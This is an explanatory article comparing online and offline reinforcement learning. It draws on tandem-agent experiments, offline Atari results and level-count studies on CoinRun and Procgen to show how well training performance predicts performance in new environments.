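# Online and offline reinforcement learning, and whether results in training environments predict results in new ones

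## Learning by acting, learning from recordings, and testing in a new environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards how to make a series of decisions. Engineers use it to train programs that play games or control robots, and to improve language models after their initial training on text. In online reinforcement learning, the agent acts in the environment during training and learns from the results. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed dataset, recorded earlier by people or other programs, and does not interact with the environment until training is over.

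Learning from recordings is useful where acting is slow, expensive or dangerous. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give the example of medicine in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It would be dangerous to let a half-trained program treat patients, but it can learn from hospital records of what doctors did and how the patients fared.

However an agent learned, people usually want to use it somewhere new, such as a game level it has never played, a different patient or another website. This raises the questions of whether agents that learned by acting cope better with new environments than agents that learned from recordings, and how well a good score in the training environments predicts a good score in new ones.

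### A game with one coin

Consider a game on a five-by-five grid with a few walls. The player, or *agent*, starts in the top left corner, and a coin lies in another square. The *state* is whatever determines what can happen next, here the player's position. The *actions* are moves in the four directions. The *reward* is 1 for reaching the coin, which ends the *episode*, and 0 for every other move. In textbooks such as Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the *environment* is everything outside the agent.

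A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. In modern systems it is a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. The *return* is the total reward in one episode, often discounted so that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ (gamma) a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, taking the coin on the first move gives a return of 1, and taking it on the third gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Such a set-up is formally called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

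Language models fit the same scheme. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt plus the text written so far as the state, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. A complete answer is one episode.

### Who produced the data, and when

Online and offline reinforcement learning differ in whether new data arrive during training. Data are on-policy if they come from the current version of the policy being trained, and off-policy if they come from any other source. Zhao and colleagues keep these two distinctions separate, which is useful because an algorithm can be both online and off-policy. For example, many game-playing agents store past experience in a replay buffer and keep learning from episodes that much older versions of the policy played.

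Some offline methods ignore rewards. Behavioural cloning, for example, uses supervised learning to predict the action the expert took in each recorded state. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behavioural cloning applied to a pretrained model, usually a language model.

| Method | Who produced the data | New data during training | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | The current policy | Yes | Yes |
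| Q-learning with a replay buffer | Current and earlier versions of the policy | Yes | Yes |
| Offline Q-learning | Other people or programs | No | Yes |
| Behavioural cloning, SFT | Usually an expert | No | No |

Real training methods don't always fit neatly into one of these rows. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on teaching language models mathematics, describes a method in which a fine-tuned model writes many answers, a rule discards the wrong ones, and the model then trains on the rest by ordinary SFT, so the rewards serve only as a filter. In one version, all the answers come from the starting model. In another, the current model keeps generating new answers throughout training, which makes the same copying procedure online and on-policy.

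In reinforcement learning, "online" means that the agent's own actions produce the data. Elsewhere in machine learning, "online learning" means learning from a stream of data, traditionally one example at a time, and the learner need not influence what arrives next. Older papers call the offline setting "batch" reinforcement learning, a name that Levine and colleagues avoid because "batch" has other uses.

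### Two ways to improve a policy

Many algorithms work by estimating values. The Q-value of an action in a given state, written Q(s, a), is the return to expect if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy from then on. Q-learning estimates these values for the best possible policy, and corrects its estimate after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

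Here r is the reward that followed, s′ is the next state, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The first two terms in the bracket form the target, which is the reward received plus the algorithm's current estimate of the best next action's value. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. Suppose the player is two moves from the coin, the estimate for moving towards it is still 0, and the estimate for the final move is already 1. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and with α = 0.5 the estimate rises from 0 to 0.45. Over many episodes, the estimates for moves towards the coin from farther away rise in the same way.

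The Q-learning update needs only a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It doesn't matter who chose the action, so Q-learning can use off-policy data and in principle can learn from recordings alone. Levine and colleagues describe the simplest version, which fills the replay buffer with the dataset and collects no more data. In practice this often fails, largely because of extrapolation error, a wrong value estimate for an action that appears rarely or never in the data.

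Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly. They sample some behaviour and then raise the probability of the actions in better-than-average attempts and lower it in the others. The measure of "better than average" is called the advantage. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a version for language models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of G answers to the same question q and each answer o_i gets a reward r_i. Without its safeguards, the update follows this gradient:

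$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t} \hat{A}_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t}), \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here θ is the network's parameters, π_θ is the policy, and |o_i| is the number of tokens in answer i. If one answer out of four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each token of the right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each token of the wrong answers gets about −0.58. If all four answers are right, or all wrong, the rewards don't differ, so the group contributes nothing. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model. The advantage formula was still in use two years later, for instance in *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026).

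GRPO is simple because it needs no second network to estimate values. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) points out a drawback of this design, which is that the whole episode shares one score, so the method cannot identify which step deserved the credit. GRPO also needs answers from the current policy or one very close to it. In theory, one can reuse older data by weighting each episode by the ratio of its probabilities under the new and old policies. But this ratio is a product over the steps of the episode, and Levine and colleagues judge the resulting estimates too noisy for many practical problems.

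### Training environments and test environments

So far the grid has had one layout. A *contextual Markov decision process* describes a whole family of environments. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines it by adding a context to the state. The context is whatever distinguishes one environment from another, such as a game level, an instruction or the friction of a floor. It stays the same throughout an episode but may change between episodes. It can alter the rewards, the starting state, what the agent observes and how the environment responds to actions. The agent usually does not observe the context directly, as *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) notes, and has to rely on what the screen or the sensors show. In a practical example from Kirk and colleagues, each patient is a context,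 and a new patient may react differently to the same drug.

Researchers train an agent on one set of contexts and test it on another, with no further learning during the test. In Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels a program generates from random seeds, the standard protocol is to train on 200 levels and test on the full range of levels. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, use a stricter rule that the two sets share no contexts.

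The test contexts may come from the same source as the training contexts, as new Procgen levels do, or they may differ systematically. These are usually called in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests, and some papers, such as *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), set aside a separate group of contexts for each. Many out-of-distribution cases come from robotics. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) treats a mismatch in physical properties such as mass, friction and delay as a difference between the training and evaluation distributions.

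The generalisation gap is average performance in the training environments minus average performance in unseen ones:

$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\mathrm{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\mathrm{test}})$$

where R is the expected return of policy π over a set of contexts. A small gap sounds like good news, but it is easy to misread. Take two agents with invented scores between 0 and 1. Agent A scores 0.55 in training and 0.50 in the test, a gap of 0.05. Agent B scores 0.90 and 0.60, a gap of 0.30. B's gap is six times as large, and B is still the better agent in the new environments. An agent that acts at random would probably have a gap of about zero, having learned nothing that it could fail to carry over.

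Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test performance as the main measure and the gap as a supplement. They do see a case for preferring a small gap, because benchmarks often differ greatly from the environment where the agent will be used. Someone who has to trust a policy there may care more that its performance stays close to its performance in training than that its average is high. That is a reason to report the gap, but hardly a reason to choose agent A if the test environments resemble the real ones.

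It also helps to know what random play would score. If it scores 0.45 in both sets of environments, Agent A is only 0.10 above random play in training and 0.05 above it in the test, so it has lost half of its advantage. Agent B started with a much larger advantage, 0.45, and lost two thirds of it, leaving 0.15.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared agents that had learned online with random play on eight Procgen games. In heist, the agents averaged 2.88 on unseen levels and random play averaged 3.15, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. Longer training raised the agents' score on the training levels to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play there, but left their score on unseen levels unchanged. The way an agent picks its actions can also determine whether it beats random play. In miner, where random play scored 1.17 on unseen levels, the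 same trained networks scored 5.93 when they drew actions at random according to the policy's probabilities and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. These were short training runs with modest computing power, so the scores are little guide to what the best agents can do on Procgen, but they show that the gap between training and unseen scores can hide whether an agent does better than random play.

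### Unfamiliar states and changed environments

People use the phrase "distribution shift" for two different problems, and the comparison of online with offline learning gets muddled when they run together.

A policy learned from recordings can fail even when the environment stays the same. Say the recordings come from an expert who always walks along the top wall and then down to the coin. If a cloned policy makes one wrong move and ends up in the middle of the grid, the data contain no example of what to do from there. The states an agent visits depend on its policy, so a policy that differs from the one behind the recordings will tend to drift into states that the recordings cover thinly or not at all. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy has to differ somewhat because the aim is to do better than the recorded behavior. Many offline algorithms therefore deliberately underestimate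 the value of actions that the dataset does not support, an approach called pessimism.

The other problem is that the environment itself changes. For example, the coin moves to another corner, or the walls move. A policy that plays perfectly from every square of the old layout can still fail in the new one. Kirk and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning research traditionally used "generalisation" to refer to new states within the same environment, but their survey covers only new environments.

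When an agent learning online reaches an unfamiliar state, such as a square in the middle of the grid, that state becomes training data. But practising on one layout, even a million times, gives the agent no experience of another. So the best-known argument for learning by acting does not seem to apply to new environments.

The two problems interact, though. In a new layout, an agent will probably make more mistakes and land in odd positions more often, so practice at getting out of them might help. As some evidence for this, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* cites 2023 work by Jiang and colleagues in which agents that kept exploring throughout training did better in test contexts. However, a large archive may include recordings from thousands of layouts, more than an online agent could feasibly practise in. We can't tell by reasoning alone which effect is larger.

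### How small errors add up

The danger of unfamiliar states has a simple arithmetic. Let a cloned policy choose wrongly on 1% of steps while it stays in states like those in the data, and let an episode last 100 steps. Suppose first that the policy never recovers: after its first error it is lost, and every later action is wrong too. It acts wrongly at step t if it has erred at any point up to t, which has probability 1 − 0.99^t. The expected number of mistakes is the sum over all the steps:

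$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \left(1 - 0.99^{t}\right) \approx 37$$

A policy that always recovers at once makes 100 × 0.01 = 1 mistake on average.

The difference also grows with the length of the episode. At an error rate of 0.1%, the policy that never recovers makes about 4.9 mistakes in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of mistakes. For the policy that recovers, the expected number only doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2.

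Levine and colleagues present the general result, which comes from work by Ross and others in 2011. With H steps in an episode and an error rate ε on the expert's states, the best guarantee for behavioural cloning is that the expected number of mistakes stays below a constant plus H²ε. In the example, H²ε is 100, well above the 37 expected mistakes. In a procedure called DAgger, the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reaches, and the learner trains on those answers. DAgger's guarantee is a constant plus Hε. The bound grows linearly with H instead of quadratically because ε is now the error rate on the states that the learner itself visits, so it still holds when the learner has strayed from the expert's states.

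This result is about imitation, so it does not prove that online reinforcement learning beats offline. DAgger needs an expert it can consult during training, which an ordinary online agent learning from rewards does not have, and behavioural cloning ignores the rewards that offline reinforcement learning uses. Levine and colleagues offer the comparison as a warning about distribution shift.

Later work has narrowed even the gap in imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) first note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that DAgger's advantage from interaction depends on recoverability, which they define as the most return that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On the open grid, a wrong move wastes a step or two. If some squares were pits that ended the game, and every step of survival earned a reward, one wrong move could lose almost the entire return,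 and DAgger's guarantee would become quadratic as well.

They then show that cloning can do better than the old bound if it minimises the logarithmic loss, which means maximising the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's recorded actions. Language models are already trained this way. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state and the policy uses the same parameters at every step, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows only linearly with the length of the episode. The proof bounds the probability that the policy deviates from the expert at least once in an episode, and that bound shrinks with more demonstrations and does not depend on the episode's length.

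The figure of 37 still holds because it is calculated from a given error rate. At an error rate of 1% per step, 63% of 100-step episodes contain at least one error. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, longer demonstrations provide more information about a single shared policy, so the error rate per step has to fall as episodes get longer.

Quadratic growth is still possible when the policy has separate parameters for each step or when the expert chooses randomly among actions. For the shared-parameter case, Foster and colleagues prove that no online imitation method can improve on cloning in every case. These results assume that the network can represent the expert's policy, which they acknowledge may not hold in practice. To check their results, they trained experts by reinforcement learning on a simulated walking robot and on the Atari game BeamRider, cloned them, and varied the episode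 length. With rewards rescaled to make long and short episodes comparable, the clones' shortfall did not grow with episode length on the robot and shrank slightly on BeamRider.

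## Two Atari agents that learn from the same experience

An online agent chooses its own actions, so it usually learns from different data than an offline agent does. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of agents on identical experience to test whether choosing the actions matters when the data are the same. One agent in each pair played an Atari game, and the other learned only from recordings of that play. The second agent generally did far worse.

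The design comes from a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. They reared kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair could walk, and its movements carried the other around, so both saw much the same things. After eight weeks, the kittens that had walked could tell a shallow edge from an apparent drop, and the kittens that had ridden showed no sign of telling them apart. Later researchers found this hard to replicate. In 1988, Walk and colleagues reported that kittens that could not walk did learn to perceive depth if they had something interesting to watch, such as toy racing cars, so the kittens that rode in the original experiment may have paid less attention. The Atari version avoids this complication because both agents perform the same learning step on every piece of data.

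### The tandem set-up

Both agents use Double DQN, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the value of each action from the game screen. The active agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε (epsilon) it picks one at random. Its experience goes into a replay buffer that holds the latest million transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Both networks then train on the same batches from this buffer, in the same order. They have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights. Training lasts 200 rounds of a million steps, and after each round both agents play separately for 500,000 steps as a test.

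The agents play the same game in training and testing, so the experiment measures how well a policy performs in unfamiliar states of that game, not whether it transfers to a new environment.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) had already reported this failure on a simulated one-legged robot. In every trial, an agent that learned from another agent's data did much worse than the agent that produced the data. Ostrovski and colleagues reproduced the failure on 57 Atari games, on several simpler tasks and with a second type of agent, and named it the tandem effect.

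After 100 million steps, the two networks gave their highest value to different actions in more than 75% of states, averaged over the 57 games. They gave similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions differed more. In about 12 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

### How one overestimated action ruins a policy

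Fujimoto and colleagues, who introduced the term "extrapolation error", gave three reasons why an agent may misjudge an action. The data may not contain the action. They may contain too few examples of it to show how often each outcome follows. Even with enough examples, training gives most weight to whatever is common in the data, so the network can fit common actions well and rare ones badly.

Suppose that in some state, going up earns a return of 10 and going down earns 4, and either move ends the episode. The active agent prefers up. With ε = 0.01, it picks at random on 1% of its visits, and half of those picks are up anyway, so in 1,000 visits it goes up about 995 times and down 5 times. Now let the passive network estimate up correctly at 10 and down wrongly at 12. Its average error over the recorded actions is tiny:

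$$\frac{995 \times 0 + 5 \times 8}{1000} = 0.04$$

But a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, goes down every time and earns 4 instead of 10. An equally large underestimate would do no harm, because the policy would still go up if its estimate for down were −4.

If the active agent made the same mistake, it would go down on its next visit and receive 4. With a step size of 0.5, its estimate for down would fall from 12 to 8, and it would go back to choosing up. Acting corrects such mistakes because the agent tries the actions it overrates and sees what rewards they bring, but the passive agent's mistakes don't affect the data it receives.

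The passive agent does receive the five recorded moves down. If it kept its estimates in a table with a separate entry for each state and action, five updates would lower its estimate for moving down from 12 to 4.25. But in a neural network, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, so the far more numerous updates for other moves and states can then raise the estimate for moving down.

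These side effects are surprisingly large. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that in a typical DQN agent on Atari, a single update on 32 transitions changes the preferred action in about 10% of all states. When they asked more than 50 specialists how many updates such a change would take, the median answer was 1,000. The constant switching can help an online agent by leading it to try different actions, but a passive agent, which also switches, never sees the results. The preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update late in training, when performance had stopped improving. The 75% disagreement between the tandem agents therefore does not by itself prove that the passive agent plays badly, and its scores are better evidence of how well it plays.

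### Three suspected causes

Ostrovski and colleagues considered three explanations, which can work together: bootstrapping, the data, and the neural network's tendency to generalise wrongly. They ran most of their tests on Breakout, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

Bootstrapping can spread an error to actions that the data cover well. In the example, a move that leads to the state with the overestimated action should have a target of 0.9 × 10 = 9, but the passive network computes 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes how this can become a feedback loop. Raising the estimate for a recorded action can also raise the estimates for similar, unrecorded actions, which are then used to compute the next targets.

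To test this explanation, Ostrovski and colleagues used the active agent's networks to compute the passive agent's targets, so that both agents trained towards the same targets. The passive network no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games, such as Pong. Bootstrapping therefore makes the problem worse but is not its main cause.

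The data made a larger difference. The passive agent's score, as a fraction of the active agent's, rose substantially when the active agent took more random actions and fell when it took fewer. The comparison has to be relative because random actions also hurt the active agent in games that need precise control. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes ignored the chosen action and repeated the previous one, had no substantial effect. This fits the explanation, since such randomness doesn't add examples of actions the active agent rarely chose. Giving the passive agent a larger replay buffer mostly delayed its decline. Training it more often on the same data made it worse, so its problem wasn't too little training.

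The evidence about the neural network is less direct. In one test, the passive network learned to copy the active network's values for all actions, including those the active agent had not taken. This greatly reduced the gap and closed it in some games, so the network could evidently represent a much better policy than it had found by itself. In another test, the passive agent borrowed some of its five layers from the active agent and trained only the rest. It did better the more layers it borrowed, and it matched the active agent when it trained only the last layer. Ostrovski and colleagues take this as a sign that a network with fewer trainable layers has less room to generalise wrongly. However, an agent that borrows four layers also receives most of what the active agent learned, which could explain the result equally well.

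They also varied the size of the networks on small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The main text reports a smaller gap for wider networks and a larger one for deeper networks, but the appendix reports the opposite for both. The main text's finding on depth agrees with Schaul and colleagues, who saw more policy churn in deeper networks and very little when they trained only a linear layer.

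### A good agent that gets worse

In the tandem experiment, the passive agent has to learn the game from scratch. Ostrovski and colleagues also tried a version that looked easier, called the forked tandem. They trained one agent normally for part of the run, then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the original's games. The copy therefore started as a good player, and its data came from the same policy it started with.

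The copy's performance still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. The data are on-policy only at the moment of copying. Once training changes which actions the copy rates highest, it needs data on actions that the original almost never takes. The decline was slower when the copy trained on a frozen replay buffer, which holds fewer transitions but includes data from many successive versions of the policy. It was also slower when the original took more random actions.

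Q-learning uses the highest estimate in its targets, which favours overestimates. To test whether this caused the failure, Ostrovski and colleagues instead used ordinary supervised learning to train the copy to predict the returns that the original had actually obtained. The predictions were accurate for the recorded behaviour, but the greedy policy based on them also collapsed. A network can predict the return of going up very well without having a reliable estimate for going down.

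*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) repeated both experiments on Atari. The passive agents again did much worse, with either of two common optimisers (the procedures that turn errors into changes in the network's weights). In the forked version, performance fell with every learning method, but on most games it fell less with methods that estimate the value of the recorded behaviour than with Q-learning. Using the highest estimate, as Q-learning does, seems to make the drop worse, though performance also falls without it.

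Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture from these results that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed source of data unless something strongly restrains it. Many offline algorithms restrain learning in this way, for example by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions, but none of the agents in the tandem experiments used such restraints.

### Adding some of the agent's own data

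If the passive agent fails because it cannot test its own choices, letting it play a little should help. Ostrovski and colleagues gave each agent its own replay buffer and let the passive agent learn from a mixture of both buffers. When 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the tandem effect shrank substantially, and with an even mixture it disappeared.

Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, ran a similar test on 55 Atari games, and the passive agent still clearly underperformed even though it produced 10% of the data. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because their two agents shared one buffer and trained on the same batches, whereas the agents in the earlier test had separate buffers and only the passive one trained on a mixture.

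Lin and colleagues studied groups of ten agents that pool their experience, a common way to explore a game more widely. Each agent produces a tenth of the data and learns from all of it. In most games, the individual agents did worse than a single agent that produced the same total amount of data alone. But they did better than the passive agent in the pair, which also produced 10% of its data itself but got the other 90% from one partner instead of nine. Lin and colleagues infer that the wider coverage probably helped, but not enough to make up for how little of the data each agent produced itself.

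*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended the tandem experiment to DreamerV3. This agent learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and trains its policy on those predictions. An offline agent can practise any action in the model, but its policy learns to exploit the model's errors, which go uncorrected without new data. Across 31 tasks, mostly simulated robots, offline agents generally did worse than the active agents whose data they used. In some tasks, a tandem agent did worse even when it had exactly the same world model as the active agent throughout training, so the model's errors were not the only problem.

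Adding 10% of the agent's own data brought performance back to the active agent's level. A more selective version collected data only when the world model's error on the agent's own test episodes was more than 1.35 times its error on stored ones. It needed an average of 5.67%. That figure excludes the test episodes, so the real amount of interaction was higher. In a few tasks, such as a small version of Space Invaders, the offline agent learned faster than the active one without any added data, because it had good games to learn from at the start.

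Training on equal parts old recordings and new experience has also worked in practice. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) used this mixture on 30 tasks and outperformed earlier methods by up to 2.5 times. The same method was not suitable for training on recordings alone.

### Offline agents that succeeded on Atari

If acting helps because it supplies data on the actions an agent overrates, recordings that already contain many examples of those actions should also work. Two years before the tandem experiment, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had trained successful Atari agents entirely from recordings. They trained DQN agents online on 60 games and saved all their experience, from the first random moves to the final skilled play. Each dataset contained 50 million transitions. They then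 trained new agents offline on these datasets and compared them with the fully trained online agent, using a scale on which random play scores 0% and the online agent scores 100%.

| Offline method | Median score | Games won against online DQN, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with its original optimiser | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN with the newer Adam optimiser | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN, which estimates a range of possible returns | 118.9% | 45 |
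| REM, which trains on random mixtures of many value estimates | 123.8% | 49 |

None of these methods forces the policy to stay close to the recorded actions. But they had two advantages that an offline agent might not have in practice. They trained for five times as many updates as the online agent, and Agarwal and colleagues tested them in the real games to decide when to stop training. This mattered because performance declined after too much training, as we would expect from the conjecture by Ostrovski and colleagues.

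Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that the amount of data explains the different results. Their replay buffer held one million transitions at a time, 2% as many as one of the 50-million-transition datasets. Agarwal and colleagues tested smaller random selections of episodes on five games. With 10% of the data, QR-DQN and REM still roughly matched the online agent on most of the games, but with 1% they did far worse. The tandem buffer's size is between these two, though its data was less varied because it came only from the most recent play.

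The variety of the data seems to matter as much as the quantity. When Agarwal and colleagues kept only the first tenth of the recordings, in which the players were still weak, QR-DQN and REM outperformed the best of those players on most games. In contrast, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) used Atari data from a single partly trained policy in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Many of the algorithms they tested did worse than both that policy and DQN trained online with the same amount of data.

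The learning algorithm also matters, as the jump from 83.4% to 111.9% with a new optimiser shows, but changing it did not remove the tandem effect. In the tandem experiments, the same optimiser improved both agents but left the gap between them about the same. When QR-DQN was the passive agent, it beat the active agent in Breakout and matched it in Space Invaders, but did worse than an ordinary passive agent in the other two games.

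Later work also succeeded with broad datasets. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) trained one network on recordings of mediocre play from 40 Atari games, and the network exceeded human scores in 40% of the games. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) collected data with agents that explored without reward, then added rewards for particular tasks. On these data, ordinary off-policy algorithms matched or outperformed algorithms designed for offline learning.

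Broad data can still leave out what matters for a task. According to *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026), random play never reaches the later stages of games such as Hero and Frostbite. A single expert does reach them, but a world model trained on recordings of that expert typically breaks down when the agent strays even slightly from the expert's path. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in expert data. Pure exploration data also gave poor results on their harder tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run, because much of it was irrelevant to the task. On the running task, they got better results from data collected by an agent rewarded both for running and for reaching states its model predicted badly.

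## How many game levels an online agent needs before it can play new ones

Testing agents on unseen levels, which the Atari experiments did not do, requires many levels. For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun, a game that generates its own levels, and used it to measure how many levels an online agent must train on before it can play new ones.

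### From 100 levels to two million

In CoinRun, the player starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching any obstacles, some of which move. The coin is the only reward. A level ends when the player gets the coin, dies or uses up 1,000 steps. The program builds each level from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. The program first picks one of three difficulty settings, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. There are 2³² seeds, or about 4.3 billion, so training and test levels are easy to keep apart.

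Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one more agent on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million steps using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy. The researchers then tested the agents on training levels and new levels, with no further learning. They ran the experiment five times with each of two networks. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

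| Training levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 97.9 | 70.5 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 95.7 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 90.2 | 78.4 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 89.2 | 87.6 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 90.0 |

The agent with an unlimited supply of levels played about two million of them, nearly all only once. If episodes were about equally long, the agent with 100 levels played each one about 20,000 times, so it could memorise them. Its training scores were among the best, but it failed a third of the new levels.

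The choice of network mattered too, but only with enough training levels. When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved about 67% of new ones. With 500, the deeper network solved almost ten percentage points more of the new levels than the other, although the two performed nearly equally on the training levels.

The number of levels needed depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents to find the way out of random mazes while seeing only the squares around them. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those mazes and 87.5% of new ones, and it took about 128,000 training mazes to close the gap. In a harder version of CoinRun, with several coins scattered over platforms, agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 1,600 training levels, they scored 10.4 on the training levels and 8.9 on new ones, and with about 410,000 they scored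 15.2 on both.

In this last game, the training score fell and then rose as the number of levels grew. The fall is unsurprising because 1,600 levels are harder to memorise than 100. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the mix of easy and hard levels in a large set, which works like a curriculum. Learning one level then helps the agent on others, including others in the training set.

### The same test on sixteen games

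*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen, including CoinRun. The seed controls the layout, the graphics and the position or timing of enemies. Each game has a hard setting, with 500 training levels and 200 million steps, and an easy setting, with 200 levels and 25 million steps. The easy setting needs about an eighth of the computing power. Researchers have since also used the games for offline learning.

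Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much better on the training levels than on new ones, and they needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games, once the set passed a certain size, adding levels also raised the training score. In eight of the games, agents trained on a single difficult level, chosen by hand, scored 0 even after 200 million steps, because random play almost never reached a reward. A varied set includes easier levels where an agent can start earning rewards.

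In another test, the levels always came in the same order, as they do in many Atari games. Agents learned to play the first several levels and seemed to be making progress, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked on other levels.

Later researchers mostly kept to 200 training levels and tried to improve how well agents learned from them. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) lists scores for eight methods. The table below shows three of them, with the training score first and then the score on new levels. IDAAC is based on PPO but uses separate networks for the policy and the value estimates. EDE is a form of Q-learning that Jiang and colleagues designed to explore more. The "blind" column gives the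 score an agent can reach without seeing the screen, and the last column gives the score for near-perfect play.

| Game | Blind | PPO | IDAAC | EDE | Near-perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 1 | 9.2 / 3.7 | 21.8 / 18.5 | 27.5 / 22.1 | 40 |
| Dodgeball | 1.5 | 5.3 / 1.6 | 4.9 / 3.2 | 15.9 / 13.3 | 19 |
| Plunder | 4.5 | 6.1 / 5.2 | 24.6 / 23.3 | 8.2 / 4.9 | 30 |
| Miner | 1.5 | 11.7 / 8.4 | 11.5 / 9.5 | 1.1 / 0.7 | 13 |
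| Heist | 3.5 | 7.1 / 2.5 | 4.5 / 3.5 | 7.2 / 1.5 | 10 |

When each game's scores are rescaled so that the blind agent gets 0 and near-perfect play gets 1, PPO averages 0.52 on training levels and 0.31 on new ones across all 16 games. IDAAC averages 0.63 on training levels and 0.50 on new ones. Better methods had therefore raised both scores by 2023, but 200 training levels were still far from enough. In Heist, a maze with locked doors, none of the eight methods did better than the blind agent on new levels. This fits Keshari's comparison with random play in the same game.

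Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the methods that do best on training levels do best on new ones. In each game, they ranked seven PPO-based methods by their scores on training levels and on new levels. In many games the two rankings agreed closely, and a gain on training levels brought an almost equal gain on new ones. In some games, the methods that ranked higher on training levels tended to rank lower on new ones, mostly where the methods had little left to gain or had made little progress. For example, the method with the highest training score in Heist, 7.4, scored only 2.8 on new levels, while IDAAC scored 4.5 on training levels and 3.5 on new ones.

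This is consistent with the CoinRun results, where the training score was almost useless as a guide, because the two comparisons differ. The CoinRun table compares agents trained on different numbers of levels, while Jiang and colleagues compared methods that all trained on the same 200. A higher training score is often a good sign when the training levels are the same, but it can't make up for having seen too few levels.

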